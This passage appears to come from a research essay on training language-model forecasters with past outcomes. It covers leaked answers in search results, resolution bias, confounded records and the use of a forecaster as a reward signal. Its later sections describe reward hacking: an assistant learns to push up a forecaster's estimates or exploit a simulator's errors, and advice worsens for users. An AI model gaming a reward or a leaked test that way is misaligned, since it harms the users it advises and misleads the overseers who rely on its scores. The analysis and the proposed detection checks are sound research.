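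Services built for AI systems have the same fault. *ForecastGym* (2026) reports that the date filter in one such service, Exa, lets through the 61% of results that have no date. Using Exa's filtered results, a Gemini model achieved a Brier score of 0.080, far better than the market's score with live evidence. Turtel and colleagues collected their headlines through Exa. They used another model to find and drop questions with leaked news, but they describe this check only for the test set.

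Leaked answers in a test set make a model look better than it is, but in a training set they can also make the model worse, because it earns rewards for spotting the answer instead of forecasting it. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of the questions they had selected from their generated set contained the answer in their text. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions reduced the model's forecasting performance, while training after removing the leaks improved it.

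A question's wording can also give away its answer indirectly. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so a question generated from an article tends to be unusually specific when the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues cite one about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. They trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions without giving it any news, and it answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

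Developers can reduce leaks but rarely remove them all. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines date filters, a language model that screens the results, date limits on other tools and a block on sites that publish the answers. *OracleProto* (2026) found leaks in 1.37% of 10,000 sampled results after filtering. If leaks were independent, a forecaster that read 20 results would meet at least one about 24% of the time. Chandak and colleagues searched stored monthly copies of the news instead of the live web, and used only news from up to a month before each question resolved.

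### Only what has already resolved

Using past events also limits which questions a developer can ask. Suppose a site posts 1,000 questions about whether something will happen within five years, and 300 of the events will happen, spread evenly over that period. After one year, 60 questions have resolved, all as yes, because a no can't be final until the deadline. A model trained on those 60 would learn to predict a 100% chance, though only 30% of the 1,000 events will happen.

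In two real datasets with this bias, Paleka and colleagues found that a forecaster could deduce the answers to at least 3.8% and 10% of the questions just from knowing that they had resolved by a certain date. Using only questions whose deadline has passed, as Turtel and colleagues did for their test set, removes the bias towards yes, but it also removes every question that takes a long time to resolve. Their test set includes questions about the highest temperature in London on a given day and the result of a football match. In *Future-as-Label*, forecasts are for events days to several weeks ahead.

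The longest possible forecast runs from the end of the model's training text to the present. Paleka and colleagues note that this window is shrinking as developers release models more often and with more recent knowledge. A model with older knowledge would allow longer forecasts, but would probably be weaker. Training on outcomes shortens the window further, because once a model has learnt January's results, a question about February is a forecast of only a few weeks, even if the model's original knowledge ended a year earlier.

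A model can learn more from a question that takes a long time to resolve if it forecasts the same event from several dates. Ye and colleagues found that using several dates instead of one improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days ahead, but by only 0.017 for those made within three days of the event. Chandak and colleagues found that training made forecasts about events up to 2028 more consistent with one another. This is encouraging, although consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

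A developer can avoid most leaks by training on live events, but then has to wait for the outcomes again. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained an agent on real outcomes for eight days in a row and reports better forecasts on 500 test questions. Training for that length of time can use only events that resolve within days.

### Why past outcomes say less about actions

Forecasting suits this method because the model's answer does not affect the outcome. If the challenger won the election, a developer can calculate the reward that a forecast of 20%, 50% or 90% would have received. Outcomes are independent of the forecasts for most questions in these datasets, but they would not be if many people acted on the forecasts.

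An action usually changes the outcome, and the records contain only the outcome of the action that someone took. If a person opened a bakery and it failed, nobody knows how that person would have done by staying in the old job. Small bets are an exception, because if a bet is too small to move the market, the price and the result are enough to calculate what it would have earned. Turtel and colleagues simulated one-share bets on their test questions in this way and estimated a profit of $52 on a total cost of $433.

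Records can also mislead about actions that people did take. Suppose a new bakery succeeds 60% of the time if the owner has savings and 20% of the time otherwise, and 80% of past owners had savings. Then 52% of the bakeries on record succeeded, and a forecaster that knows nothing about savings gets the best Brier score available to it by predicting 52%. But if only half of an assistant's users have savings, and it persuades them all to open bakeries, 40% will succeed. If success is worth 1, failure −1 and staying in the job 0, the estimated value of opening a bakery is +0.04 based on the records, but the true value for these users is −0.20.

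Recording people's savings would fix the problem in this example. In general, a developer who chooses actions from past records must assume that the records include everything that influenced both the choice and the result. This is the unconfoundedness assumption behind the surrogate index. Past records also cannot show the results of advice that nobody has yet given. The developer could instead run an experiment that randomly suggests one of two reasonable options, but would have to wait for the outcomes. Another alternative is a simulator, but an assistant can learn to exploit its consistent errors.

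### A forecaster as another system's reward

A trained forecaster could still supply early estimates of slow outcomes. A developer could collect conversations about career changes, ask the users six months later how things turned out, and train a model to predict their answers. The model could then estimate the outcome of a new conversation immediately. It could use everything the user and the assistant wrote, unlike an index built from a few measurements. The evidence for this is indirect because the published results mostly concern public events over days or weeks. Personal outcomes over months may be harder to predict.

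If a developer uses the forecaster as a reward, the assistant will learn to do whatever raises the forecaster's estimates, as with a surrogate index. The Brier score rewarded honest probabilities for the old conversations, but that doesn't ensure accurate estimates when another system starts writing new kinds. The estimates can become wrong even if the assistant writes nothing misleading. In the bakery example, the estimate of 52% gives opening a bakery a reward of +0.04, so training favours recommending it to everyone. More people without savings then follow the advice, and the success rate falls to 40% while the forecaster still predicts 52%.

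The developer could detect this by saving the forecasts and comparing them with the outcomes six months later. The Brier score would be a poor measure for this, because it would rise only from 0.250 to 0.254. Comparing the average forecast with the success rate would work much better, since with 1,000 users the 12-point gap between them is nearly eight times its standard error. Retraining the forecaster on the new conversations would involve the same six-month lag as refitting a surrogate index.
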